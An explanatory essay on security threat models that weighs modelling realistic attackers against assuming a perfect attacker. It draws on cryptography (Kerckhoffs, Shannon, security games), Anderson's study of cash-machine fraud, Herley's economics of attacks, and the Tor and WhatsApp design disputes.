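# Assuming a perfect attacker: when it is bad security practice and when it is the right standard

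## Threat models and the meaning of a perfect attacker

Security engineers protect systems that somebody may want to break, such as ciphers, locks, computer networks and nuclear plants. They have to decide how strong an attacker to plan for. An attacker (often called an "adversary" or "enemy" in the literature) is anyone or anything that tries to make the system fail. A lock that keeps out a bored teenager may not keep out a burglar, and a lock that would keep out every conceivable burglar may cost more than the contents of the house. One long-standing proposal is to assume a perfect attacker, who finds and uses the best attack available within stated rules. Security engineers disagree about when that assumption is sound practice and when it wastes effort or misleads.

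Much of the disagreement is about what "strong" means, which engineers define in a document called a threat model. It describes what a system protects and from whom, and what its designers assume the attacker wants, knows and can do.

### What a threat model contains

The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) draft for people who write its web standards, sets out the current vocabulary. An asset is something of value, and a vulnerability is a weakness in an asset or in whatever guards it. A threat is a possible event with bad effects, and an attack makes the threat real by exploiting a vulnerability. Authors who follow the guide draw a diagram of their system and list the threats to it, including those outside the standard's scope. They then give a response to each threat, which can be "accept the threat".

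*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing the defences of machine-learning systems, describes the attacker in terms of goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), an older guide for people who write internet standards, further divides capabilities into computing power and control over the system. It helps to separate the attacker's resources (the time, money, people and machines they can use) from their access (the parts of the system they can reach).

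Take a diary that its owner keeps as a file on a laptop. The owner worries about a sibling, a thief and a state.

| | Sibling | Thief | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Read the diary | Sell the laptop | Read the diary and much else |
| Knowledge | The owner's habits, pets and birthdays | Nothing about the owner | How the laptop's software works, in detail |
| Access | The laptop, whenever the owner leaves the room | The laptop, switched off, for good | Backups crossing the network; perhaps the running laptop |
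| Resources | An idle afternoon | Ordinary tools | Specialists, money, large computers |
| Adequate defence | A screen lock and a password the family cannot guess | An encrypted disk and a backup copy | Strong encryption for the backups; very little once the state is inside the running laptop |

These attackers have no clear ranking from weak to strong. The sibling has the least money but knows the most about the owner. A paper diary under the mattress would be safe from a foreign intelligence service that works only over the network, but the sibling would find it within a day. The thief mostly threatens a different asset, the laptop, along with the only copy of the diary if the owner has no backup. "Secure against the state" is too vague an aim, because the owner can do a good deal about intercepted backups but almost nothing about spying software on the laptop. The owner may have to accept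 the threat of spying software or stop writing certain things down.

In the preface to the second edition of his textbook *Applied Cryptography*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1996) divided ciphers into those good enough to keep a kid sister out of one's files and those good enough to keep out a major government. This is a fair description of mathematical strength, but it leaves out attackers who bypass the cipher, such as a kid sister who watches the password being typed.

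### Four ways in which an attacker can be strong

An attacker may know how the system works, have unlimited computing power, have access to parts of the system, or always pick the best attack. A designer can assume any of these without the others.

The assumption that the attacker knows the design goes back at least to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. By secrecy he meant that of the apparatus, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. He did not include the key, because the correspondents could change it whenever they liked. He reasoned that an army which hands the same equipment to many people may lose it in any engagement, even if its clerks are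 honest. He would have rejected the code dictionary for this reason alone.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, stated the principle most briefly in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". Cryptographers call this Shannon's maxim. The enemy in his model knows every possible way of enciphering a message and the probability of each key, but not which key is in use. Shannon expected readers to call this unrealistic, and he gave two replies. First, the assumption is weaker than it looks. If a codebreaker cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message, the type can be treated as part of the unknown key, with a probability for each possibility. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and also realistic in the long run, because the enemy will eventually find out the system. He compared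 it to game theory, which assumes that the opponent discovers one's strategy.

Neither man thought that everything could be public. Carlini and colleagues give a useful test of what may stay secret. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily after a leak, and an attacker who interacts with the system must not be able to work it out. A good password can meet both conditions, but a building's floor plan meets neither.

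Kerckhoffs's first requirement was that a cipher be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically, so he did not assume an attacker with unlimited capacity for work. Some authorities of his day argued that a cipher that takes three or four hours to break is good enough, because wartime orders matter for only that long. Kerckhoffs disagreed because the commander of a besieged town may send the relieving army information that stays sensitive for much longer, and an enemy who has broken one message can read every later message in the same key at once. Changing keys often would help, but he did not trust an army to manage it through a long campaign.

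Shannon asked what a cipher could achieve against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. His standard, perfect secrecy, requires that intercepting the enciphered message E leave the enemy's estimate of the true message M unchanged, so that P(M | E) = P(M) for every message. This is easy to achieve on a small scale. Suppose the message is a single yes or no, and the sender and receiver flipped a fair coin together beforehand. On heads the sender transmits the true answer, and on tails the opposite. An interceptor who gave "yes" a probability of p and then sees "yes" transmitted calculates the new probability as p·½ / (p·½ + (1 − p)·½), which equals p. The interceptor has learned nothing about the true answer, so more computing power would not help.

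Shannon showed that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. If two correspondents use the same coin flip to encrypt two yes-or-no answers, an interceptor learns whether the answers agree. The puzzle-page cipher that swaps each letter for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, but Shannon estimated that around 30 letters of intercepted English would usually leave only one sensible solution.

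All of this holds only if the enemy sees just the enciphered message. Shannon's key travels by some safe route, "for example by messenger", and an enemy who bribes the messenger can get the key without breaking the cipher. The attacker's access is therefore a further assumption. Rescorla and Korver openly treat the network and the computers at either end differently. They assume the attacker has nearly complete control of the network and can read, delete or alter any packet, or forge one that seems to come from a trusted machine. But they assume the computers at either end are not compromised because, they argue, protecting a conversation when the attacker already controls one of them is extraordinarily difficult, though good design can limit the damage. Designers can revisit one such assumption without changing the others. *RFC 3552 additions* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020), a draft that proposed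 extensions to the older threat model, addressed its exclusion of compromised end machines.

*On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* explains that a precise definition of security specifies what access the attacker has and what counts as a break. One common definition for digital signatures lets the attacker obtain genuine signatures on any messages, choosing each message after seeing the earlier results. The attacker wins by forging a signature on a message that the owner never signed. This definition gives the attacker a lot of access, but not the owner's private key.

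Attackers also differ in how well they choose among the attacks open to them, and a random fault does not choose at all. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it, so random testing can hardly distinguish such a system from one that never fails. An attacker who searches for the bad input may find it quickly. They study adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning system makes an error. To measure resistance, they take each ordinary input x, with correct answer y, and consider every altered version x′ whose distance from x is less than a fixed limit ε. They record the largest error that any of these versions causes, max L(f(x′), y), which is the error a perfect attacker would cause, and average it over the ordinary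 inputs.

Researchers usually can't compute that maximum exactly, so they approximate it with an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with ready-made attacks to be of very limited use. If a serious adaptive attack fails, that is some evidence that the defence works, though a better attack may still exist.

Skill in choosing is also distinct from knowledge. Shostack (2022), in *Fast, Cheap, Good*, imagines a "Flaw Oracle" that instantly and reliably finds the flaws in a system, but works only from the knowledge of the system and of security that it is given. With little of that knowledge, even the oracle would miss flaws that an average engineer on the project could point out.

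Two engineers can both say that they assume a perfect attacker and mean almost entirely different things, because most standards are severe in one respect and mild in another. Kerckhoffs assumed that the enemy had the whole apparatus but only ordinary powers of calculation. Shannon's perfect secrecy removes the limit on calculation but assumes that the messenger carrying the key is honest. In machine learning, the attacker knows everything about the model and picks the worst possible alteration, but may be unable to change any pixel by more than a tiny amount. Carlini and colleagues concede that the pixel limit matches real threats poorly, but they defend it because it is exact enough to work with and because a system that fails even this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones.

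### The perfect attacker and the almighty one

A perfect attacker has unlimited skill but must follow rules, whereas an almighty attacker has no stated limits and so wins by definition. A perfect player of noughts and crosses, for example, never makes a mistake, but a careful opponent can still draw every game because the perfect player places only one mark per turn. Careful play would not help against someone who could also erase marks.

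In machine learning, an attacker without limits could flip bits in the model's stored parameters, corrupt its input data, plant a hidden flaw during training, or replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and so would not need to make subtle changes to an image. No image classifier can resist that. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a defence needs a threat model before anyone can test it scientifically, and that without one a claim of security tends to be either unfalsifiable or trivially false. The claim is unfalsifiable if the designer can dismiss every successful attack as something no real attacker would do, and trivially false if it covers all attackers, since one of them could always replace the whole machine.

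A test against an all-powerful attacker has the same problem. Every defence fails it, from the best to the worst, so the test cannot help anyone choose between defences or improve them.

A threat model also limits what counts as breaking a defence. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a designer claims to resist alterations up to size 1.5 on one measure of distance, an attack that is small on some other measure does not break the defence, because the designer never claimed to resist it. They still think such an attack is worth publishing, since it may show that the defence is of little use in practice. Any result about a perfect attacker has this weakness, because it rests on assumptions about the world that real attackers need not respect. Even if the diary's encryption provably resists every attack on the backups, a sibling who has the password can still read the diary.

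Designers still have to exclude some threats. Rescorla and Korver observe that nearly every security system would fall to a sufficiently dedicated and resourceful attacker, and they say that one of the two purposes of a threat model is to rule some threats out of scope. *The Internet Threat Model*, part of a textbook on the protocols that secure web traffic, describes how designers who don't do this tend to try to counter every possible threat and reach deadlock.

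### The security mindset

A threat model can only cover attacks that somebody has thought of, and many capable engineers lack the habit of thinking of them. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, gives the example of Uncle Milton Industries, which sold ant farms without the ants. The buyer filled in a card with an address, and the company posted a tube of live ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that one could get ants by mail, while Schneier was interested that the company would send them to anyone you named.

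Schneier says that engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset means thinking about how things "can be made to fail". Another of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid carrying a unique code, which people paint on their valuables as proof of ownership. Schneier's thought was to paint it on somebody else's valuables and call the police. He also describes a student on a University of Washington course that tried to teach this mindset. She noticed that a car dealership had returned her car after she gave only her last name, and she asked who else could collect a car that way.

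*The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, discusses failures that seem harmless, such as misdirected ants. It argues that people with the security mindset dislike even these failures because a clever attacker can combine several into something dangerous. For example, companies used to send automatic mail from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, presumably thinking that stray replies would vanish. Someone registered the domain and received the replies, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by working out in advance what the replies might contain, or by refusing on principle to send mail from an address it did not control. The post favors the second approach because it protects people who are not clever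 enough to foresee the harm.

The security mindset helps people find possible attacks, but it does not determine which attacks deserve money and effort or how capable an attacker to assume. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, later used the phrase in a more demanding sense, which includes making a system's safety depend on as few assumptions as possible.

### Three positions

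There are three views on how strong an attacker designers should plan for. The first is that they should model the attackers they actually face, including their aims, budgets and habits. The second is that they should assume the strongest attacker the rules allow, even if no one that strong is known to exist. The third is that they should stop ranking attackers, find the assumptions that the case for the system's safety depends on, and remove as many of them as they can.

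## The case for modelling the attackers one actually faces

Engineers who model the attackers they actually face say that planning for the strongest imaginable attacker wastes effort on attacks nobody makes and leaves systems open to common ones. Schneier wants engineers to imagine how things fail, but he objects when people treat what they imagine as a forecast. In his 2010 CNN essay *Worst-Case Thinking*, he describes this habit as "imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were a certainty". After panellists at a conference gave attacks on the power grid and the financial system as their nightmare scenarios, Schneier said his was that people would keep talking about nightmare scenarios.

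### Schneier's four objections

His first objection is that worst-case thinking is only half of a cost-benefit calculation. It includes what might go wrong with a choice but leaves out the benefits and how unlikely the harm is. This is correct, though multiplying each harm by its probability isn't enough to fix it. One reader commented that a comet hitting North America would do so much damage that almost any probability would rank it first, even though nobody could do much about it. The calculation also needs to include what a countermeasure costs and how likely it is to work. Including these can favour preparing for some rare events. Another reader observed that equipment bought for a likely emergency may also serve in an unlikely one, with slightly broader training.

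Schneier also objects that worst-case thinkers make anyone who wants to act prove that disaster is impossible, which nobody can do. He thinks whoever proposes a change should justify it over the status quo. That puts the burden of proof on an official who wants a new search at airports, but also on a company that wants to build a reactor, so it doesn't always favour the bolder side. His complaint is sound only to the extent that no one, bold or cautious, should have to prove a disaster impossible.

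He adds that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear plant could melt down, but without it the country could run short of power and collapse into anarchy. Planes that fly near volcanic ash may crash, but if they are grounded, organs for transplant will not arrive. A reader replied, largely correctly, that this repeats the first objection. The contradiction arises because each side considers the worst outcome of only one option. Minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does give an answer. But that answer still depends on which outcomes people thought to list, so whoever imagines the worse disaster has an advantage.

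The last objection, that worst-case thinking rewards ignorance, is the hardest to defend. Schneier wants people to reason from what they know, and he regrets that society no longer calculates probabilities. One reader answered that nobody knows the probabilities of nearly unique events, and that inventing a figure can be worse than admitting ignorance. He cited the formulas banks had used to price mortgage securities before the financial crisis. Another pointed to the oil then spilling into the Gulf of Mexico after an accident he thought the industry had dismissed as unthinkable.

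Most of Schneier's examples come from counter-terrorism and public safety, where officials choose between expensive actions. His essay gives little reason to object to a cryptographer who tests a cipher against a perfect attacker, since the cryptographer isn't predicting that one will appear. It gives stronger reasons to object to an engineer who decides what to build and what to tell users by assuming a perfect attacker.

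### Nihilism and the Mossad

In *Stepping Up Our Game*, his opening keynote at the 2017 Black Hat security conference, Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, accused the security industry of doing this. According to ITPro's *Facebook CTO blasts security industry for focusing on 'stunt hacks'*, whose headline misstates his job, he called the attitude "security nihilism". He meant the overlapping beliefs that all attackers are perfect, that everybody faces the worst possible threat, and that any compromise made to spread a security feature more widely is a bug. Login codes sent by text message are one such compromise. They are weaker than codes from a separate device, but many more people will use them.

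Stamos argued in his speech that attackers do the simplest thing that gets them what they want, while researchers prefer difficult and impressive problems and neglect spam, harassment and the publication of people's private details. He did not think attackers were harmless, and O'Brien (2017), covering the speech for the Associated Press, noted that cyberattacks had grown into sabotage.

James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, had made a similar complaint in a humorous essay, *This World of Ours* (2014), which divides attackers into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password and some caution about strange emails will probably stop everyone else, but nothing will stop the Mossad, whose agents, he jokes, would replace the victim's phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium. Mickens complains that researchers study how to attack a pacemaker with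 a garage door opener and a Pringles can, when all he has ever wanted is an automatic way to make strong, memorable passwords.

Mickens is right that a private person can't stop some attackers, but two categories are too few. The sibling in the diary example is not the Mossad, but may well know the password. And a state that nobody could keep from one person's data can be quite easy to frustrate when it wants everyone's. It can't send an agent to each of the millions of people whose mail it wants to read, so encryption that would not save one chosen victim may still protect everybody else.

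### How thieves robbed cash machines

The best early evidence for the first view comes from banking. For *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson investigated how thieves had actually taken money from cash machines. He was advising, as an expert, hundreds of customers who were suing British banks and building societies, many over withdrawals they said they had never made. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, and studied victims' statements.

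The designers of these systems had worried mainly about protecting secret keys. A typical bank calculated each customer's four-digit PIN by encrypting the account number with a secret "PIN key", and anyone who obtained that key could forge a card for any account. Manufacturers therefore sold security modules, essentially computers in a safe, which hid the keys from the bank's own programmers. Governments planned to certify such products on the assumption that banks would install and run them almost without error and that attackers had the skills of a signals intelligence agency.

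Most of the thieves Anderson found needed no such skills. A bank clerk issued himself an extra card for the account of a housewife in Hastings and made 43 withdrawals of £200. He could hide the thefts from her because the bank's posted statements omitted any item that had already appeared on a statement from a cash machine. When she complained, the bank did not believe her, and the thief was caught only because he confessed. Two men in Winchester watched people type their PINs, then copied their cards using the full account numbers printed on discarded receipts. One make of cash machine paid out ten banknotes to anyone who typed a fourteen-digit test sequence, which a bank had printed in its branch manual.

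Managers caused much of the damage. At one bank, two members of staff had to act together to handle unissued cards and PINs, until a manager abolished the rule to save money and losses rose tenfold. Another bank advised customers to disguise a written PIN by hiding a four-letter word in a grid of random letters. Such a grid contains only about two dozen possible words, so a thief who stole it along with the card had about a 1 in 8 chance of finding the PIN in three attempts, compared with 1 in 3,333 by guessing without the grid.

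Anderson then went through the subtler technical weaknesses that had most concerned the manufacturers. Only two of the cases he listed had led to losses, and he thought both could just as easily count as implementation errors.

Anderson's findings make it hard to believe that codebreakers stayed away because the manufacturers' codes were good. One network with more than forty member banks "scrambled" its data by adding a constant to each block, and nobody protested for five years. Other banks used the RSA cipher with keys of 100 to 400 bits, when it needed at least 500 at the time. The banks' secrecy is a better reason for caution about his evidence. British banks turned complainants away and kept no central record of complaints, so he was least likely to hear about ingenious, quiet frauds.

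Anderson thought it unsafe for banks to plan only for clerks and pickpockets. In many countries organised criminals had ignored cash machines for years, and losses rose dramatically when they took an interest. He cited an estimate that about £30,000 of specialist computer time would be enough to find one of the keys that protect traffic between banks by trying every possibility. Organised criminals could afford that, and he urged banks to plan their response in advance. In *ATM Fraud and British Banks* (2005), Schneier recommended a history of the British frauds and remarked on how lucky everyone had been that criminals never discovered the catastrophic flaw. Engineers who model real attackers have to keep revising the model, and may learn that the attackers have changed only from the losses.

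### Why most weak users go unharmed

Many internet users choose poor passwords and ignore security advice, yet most come to no harm in a given year. This would be very hard to explain if attackers used every weakness open to them. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain the lack of harm by the difference between attacking one person and attacking a population. Someone determined to rob one particular person looks for that person's weakest point, but someone who attacks people in bulk has to spend the effort on all of them. Knowing the name of a customer's dog will occasionally let an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs takes far more effort than the information is worth.

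*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that the traditional model of one defender facing one attacker cannot describe everyone on the internet. In that model the attacker keeps trying until something succeeds, so the defender must block every attack, and blocking all but one is no better than blocking none. But the internet had about two billion users. Even with two million criminals, which would make them a third as common as software developers, users would outnumber attackers by a thousand to one.

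A criminal who wants money must also make a profit. Herley writes this condition as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain over all attempts, including failures, and C is the cost of an attempt, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into cash. Some attacks, such as spam, are scalable, which means that doubling the number of targets adds very little to the total cost. Most kinds of attack are not scalable, because they need some work on each victim. Anyone who uses them has to choose victims well, which is difficult when profitable victims are rare.

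Suppose that one user in 100 is worth attacking, and so are nine in ten of those who show certain signs, such as a wealthy postcode and a particular job. If only one user in 100,000 were worth attacking, fewer than 1% of the people with the same signs would be. (Herley gives 0.09%, but his approximation is too rough for signs this reliable. Bayes' theorem in full gives about 0.9%, which still supports his point.) In another of his examples, one user in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one attempt in 20 to pay. That requires a sign about 500 times as common among people worth attacking as among everyone else. Herley calculates the same ratio as about 14.5 for mammograms, which have decades of research and millions of examples behind them.

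Even a successful break-in may earn the attacker little. A thief with a stolen bank password can move money, but the bank can reverse most transfers once it discovers the fraud. The thief therefore recruits "money mules", people who receive the transfer and send the money on irreversibly. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does.

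*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that criminals who work on victims one at a time need people whose value is both visible and far above average, and fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Their selectiveness protects the average user much more than someone who is famous or visibly rich.

Herley's reasoning covers only attackers who want money. A stalker or an intelligence service may be willing to run at a loss, and Herley accepts the traditional model for settings that need high assurance. His conclusion also depends on costs that can change. If somebody automates the work on each victim, an unprofitable attack becomes scalable. He mentioned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, only as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups, but it has since become a major criminal business.

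### Claims that no observation can refute

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) examines the reasons experts give for demanding a defence. Suppose an expert says that a six-character password is insecure. The expert is proved right if a thief guesses it, but if nobody does for years, the expert can say that it hasn't happened yet. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even this doesn't refute the expert's claim. Experience can confirm a claim of insecurity but can't refute it unless the claim sets a time limit.

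The same holds for any statement that a measure is necessary. To refute "passwords must be longer than six characters", one would have to produce a secure password of six characters or fewer, and no observation shows that a password is secure. Rewording the claim does not help much. "Without this measure an attack *can* happen" is true of any attack that remains possible with the measure in place. Equal outcomes with and without a measure don't refute "this measure improves security", since passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks. If the warning applies only "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough.

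Lists of required measures therefore tend to grow. A newly discovered or merely imagined attack can add a measure, but no observation can remove one. The list may eventually become impossible to follow. For example, using a different random password for every account is sufficient to stop a theft at one site from affecting the others. Experts who treat it as necessary are asking a person with 100 accounts to remember 100 passwords of 40 random bits each, or 4,000 bits in total, plus about 525 more to match passwords to accounts. Herley compares this to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Since people can't do it, they drop some of the rules, and the experts have given them no tested way to decide which.

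Experts have trouble even with small questions. In the slides for a lecture on *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley recalls a 2009 dispute about whether websites should hide passwords behind dots as users type them. Schneier agreed with a proposal to stop hiding them, and a week later, after a furious argument online, wrote that he had probably been wrong.

Herley does not object to claims that a defence is sufficient. Cryptographers can prove that a method for agreeing on a secret key is secure under stated assumptions, and a successful attack would show that something in the claim was wrong. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues more generally that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. An engineer can therefore reasonably claim that a design withstands the best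 attack within stated rules. Herley's criticism applies if the engineer also claims that no weaker defence would be enough.

His remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, then check whether it does. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot report, for instance, that firms with strict rules on password composition seem to fare no better than firms without them. This method needs many failures, each small enough to bear. Banks and websites have plenty, but an engineer whose first failure would be a disaster can't collect the data.

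### Tor and WhatsApp

A standard that is too strict may also drive people away from a system that would have protected them. Tor is a free network that hides who is visiting which website. It normally sends each connection through three computers run by volunteers, so that none of them knows both ends. Its designers stated in 2004 that it would not protect against someone who watches the whole network, because that person can match the timing of traffic entering and leaving it. They could have made this matching harder by delaying messages or adding dummy traffic, but web browsing would have become slow or expensive and many people would have stopped using Tor. Their leaving would also have weakened the anonymity of the remaining users, because each user hides among the others.

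Paul Syverson, one of Tor's designers, has called this all-seeing observer both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because hardly anyone can watch every link in a worldwide network. It is too weak because it only watches, while an attacker with far fewer resources can run a few of the volunteer computers or delay traffic to recognise it later. A network built to defeat only the all-seeing observer could still fall to attackers of modest means. Tor's choice does leave some people exposed, since an observer who sees both ends of one person's connection doesn't need to see the rest of the network.

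The dispute over WhatsApp began in January 2017, when the *Guardian* reported that the messaging service had a "backdoor". WhatsApp encrypts messages with a key held on the recipient's phone, and a new phone gets a new key. If the key changed before a message was delivered, the sender's app automatically encrypted the message again with the new key and sent it. The app told the sender about the change only afterwards, and only if the sender had turned on a setting for such warnings. Anyone who controlled WhatsApp's servers could in principle pretend that the recipient had a new phone and collect the undelivered messages. Signal, a rival app, held such messages back until the sender approved the new key.

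WhatsApp's defenders replied that people change phones all the time, and that holding messages back would leave many undelivered to stop a rare and detectable attack. Dozens of security researchers signed an open letter asking the *Guardian* to retract the story, because frightened users might move to text messages, which lack end-to-end encryption. The newspaper later dropped the word "backdoor", and its readers' editor found the reporting flawed. Both sides accepted the technical facts but had different users in mind. A dissident whose government can put pressure on WhatsApp has good reason to prefer Signal's rule. Schneier's demand for probabilities applies to the researchers' prediction about text messages as much as to the attack.

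### Excluding attackers because they are hard to stop

Tor's designers said openly which attacker they could not stop. Critics of the first view suspect that many other defenders also leave out attackers they cannot stop, but justify it by calling those attackers unlikely or unimportant. *Rationalizing threat models*, a blog post, begins with an earthworm, for whom rain is a greater danger than early birds. The worm would do better to admit that it has no defence against rain than to say that any attacker able to control the weather has already won.

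The post's main example is the company firewall. For about 25 years, companies treated traffic from inside their own network as harmless and traffic from outside as possibly hostile, even though employees can be hostile and outsiders can get in. Office computers sat in one building with one or a few connections to the internet, where a firewall could filter the traffic. Administrators were also afraid to update the machines inside because updates broke things, so those machines were full of known flaws. Companies defended the perimeter because it was what they could defend, and only then adopted a threat model that focused on it.

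*Rationalizing threat models* accepts that the firewalls were the practical choice. It warns that people can come to believe their own excuse and then fail to notice when a real solution arrives. It suggests that trust in the internal network may have delayed the move from telnet (unencrypted remote login) to its encrypted successor, ssh, but acknowledges having no evidence for this.

Daniel Gruss, a security researcher at Graz University of Technology, gives more recent examples in his lecture *Every Threat Model is Wrong*. Chip makers sell hardware that is supposed to protect a customer's program even from the operator of the computer it runs on. Gruss shows an attack on a program that checks six-digit login codes one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. By observing how far the check gets, the operator can work out each digit separately, in at most 60 guesses instead of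 a million. Gruss lists "not part of our threat model" among manufacturers' replies to such problems and points out that the attack still works.

Those who model real attackers can accept this criticism without giving up their view. *Rationalizing threat models* agrees with Shostack that a threat nobody can mitigate can't be a requirement. It proposes that designers keep a list of "would-be requirements", each with the threat to it and the reason they can't yet meet it, such as expense, missing technology or harm to users. They would review this list regularly. Gruss similarly wants designers to list the threats they aim to stop separately from those they don't know how to handle. A company that had listed hostile traffic on its own network as an unsolved problem would have had a reason to reconsider it when ssh appeared.

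## The case for assuming the strongest attacker

Designers who choose which attackers to plan for can leave out the inconvenient ones, as companies did when they trusted everything behind the firewall. Engineers who assume the strongest attacker instead write down what an attacker may see and do, and accept a defence only if no attack within those limits breaks it. The best argument for this standard is that it has exposed flaws that people had missed in years of use or easier tests. Cryptographers have taken it furthest and defined it most precisely.

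### The game of two messages

In their university course notes, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Bellare and Rogaway (2005) describe how cryptographers traditionally worked. Somebody proposed a cipher, others looked for attacks, and the designer repaired the flaws they found and tried again. Nobody could tell when the process had finished. People trusted a cipher largely because a renowned codebreaker had studied it and failed to break it, which Bellare and Rogaway consider a poor foundation for a science. They want a definition of a successful attack that also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

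Such a definition is hard to write. It can't require that an attacker never find out the message, because anyone can guess, and a guess at a single yes or no is right half the time. It also isn't enough to require that the attacker can't find the whole key. Bellare and Rogaway imagine a polling station that sends in a list of votes, each written as Y or N, using a cipher that always replaces a given letter with the same other letter. The encrypted list contains only two different letters. A voter who intercepts it can compare the letter in her own position with how she voted, and then read everybody else's vote without learning how the cipher replaces the other 24 letters.

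Cryptographers therefore define privacy through a game between an attacker and a referee who holds the secret key. Before the game starts, the referee flips a coin to choose "left" or "right". The attacker then submits a left message and a right message, which must be the same length because encryption does not normally hide length. The referee encrypts the message on the chosen side and returns the result. The attacker may repeat this many times, choosing each new pair after studying the earlier results, while the referee keeps the same side and key. At the end, the attacker has to say which side the referee chose.

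The attacker's "advantage" measures how much better than guesswork the answer is:

Adv(A) = Pr[A answers "right" | referee encrypts right] − Pr[A answers "right" | referee encrypts left]

An attacker who ignores the evidence has an advantage of 0, and one who is always correct has an advantage of 1. Because the coin is fair, the advantage equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability of a correct answer. An attacker who is right three times in four therefore has an advantage of 0.5. *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2017) takes the absolute value of the difference, since an attacker who is reliably wrong could reverse the answer. It uses the same formula for any security property that can be expressed as a pair of experiments like these.

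Letting the attacker write the messages is less absurd than it may seem, because the voter at the polling station wrote one letter of hers, and that was enough. The assumption also makes the result general. Bellare and Rogaway show that if attackers can't tell apart even messages they picked themselves, they can't learn anything significant about messages other people picked. This holds even when they already know a good deal, such as that a message to a stockbroker must be either "buy" or "sell".

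The game exposes a real design fault. A block cipher scrambles a short, fixed-length block of data, and the simplest way to encrypt a long message is to cut it into blocks and scramble each one separately. The attacker submits one message made of two identical blocks and another made of two different blocks. If the two encrypted blocks match, the referee must have encrypted the first message. The attacker wins every time with a single request, however good the block cipher is. Any method that always turns the same message into the same output under a given key fails in two requests. The attacker submits the pair X and Y, then the pair Y and Y, and checks whether the two results are equal. An encryption method can pass only if it mixes in fresh randomness or keeps some kind of count.

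### Unlimited and limited computing power

The coin-flip cipher that illustrated Shannon's perfect secrecy extends to messages of any length. To encrypt a message M of m bits, the correspondents flip m coins to make a key K, and the sender reverses each bit of M where K has a 1. This produces the ciphertext C = M ⊕ K. The receiver reverses the same bits again to recover M. Cryptographers call this cipher the one-time pad.

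For any message M and any intercepted text C, exactly one key, M ⊕ C, turns M into C. All 2ᵐ keys are equally likely, so the probability of seeing C is 1/2ᵐ whatever the message was. If an interceptor sees 101, the key was 111 if the message was 010 and 100 if the message was 001, and both keys are equally likely. In a game with a single pair of messages, the attacker's advantage is therefore exactly zero, however much computing power the attacker has. The letter-swapping cipher lacks this property even for a single three-letter word. Bellare and Rogaway calculate that FEE becomes XYY under one key in 650, while FAR can never become XYY because it has no repeated letter.

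The one-time pad is rarely practical, because Shannon's rule about the number of keys means the correspondents need a secure way to exchange a gigabyte of key for every gigabyte of messages. Most people want a short key, such as 128 bits, that protects any amount of data. No cipher with such a key can withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could try all 2¹²⁸ keys and keep the one that gives a sensible message.

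Modern cryptographers therefore limit the attacker's computing power but keep the other generous assumptions. Boneh and Shoup suggest 10,000 computers running for ten years as an upper limit for a determined and wealthy attacker. If each computer tried a billion keys a second, together they would test about 3 × 10²¹ keys, giving them roughly one chance in 10¹⁷ of finding a particular 128-bit key. Bellare and Rogaway express the general aim as a bound on the attacker's chance of success. For example, an attacker who spends t steps of computation should succeed with a probability of at most t/2²⁰⁰. Because the bound doesn't depend on the attacker's method, a proof of it covers every method that fits within t steps, including ones that nobody has invented.

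For theoretical work, Boneh and Shoup call an advantage "negligible" if it shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every fixed power c as n grows, where n is a setting that designers raise to get more security. By this definition 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not, even though 1/n¹⁰⁰ is far smaller at n = 10. They warn that such definitions match the everyday meaning of "negligible" only very crudely. An engineer who wants to know whether a particular key is long enough needs actual numbers.

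The proofs also depend on assumptions. Nobody has proved that the underlying mathematical problems, such as finding the factors of a very large number, are hard, and many protocols would fail if these problems turned out to be easy. Bellare and Rogaway also assume that users keep their keys safe, and they leave break-ins, bribed administrators and stolen backup tapes to other specialists. The strongest attacker in cryptography is strong only within these limits, and the thieves Anderson studied mostly worked outside them. Within these limits, one advantage of assuming the strongest attacker is that a system that survives a clever enemy should also survive noisy lines and careless programmers.

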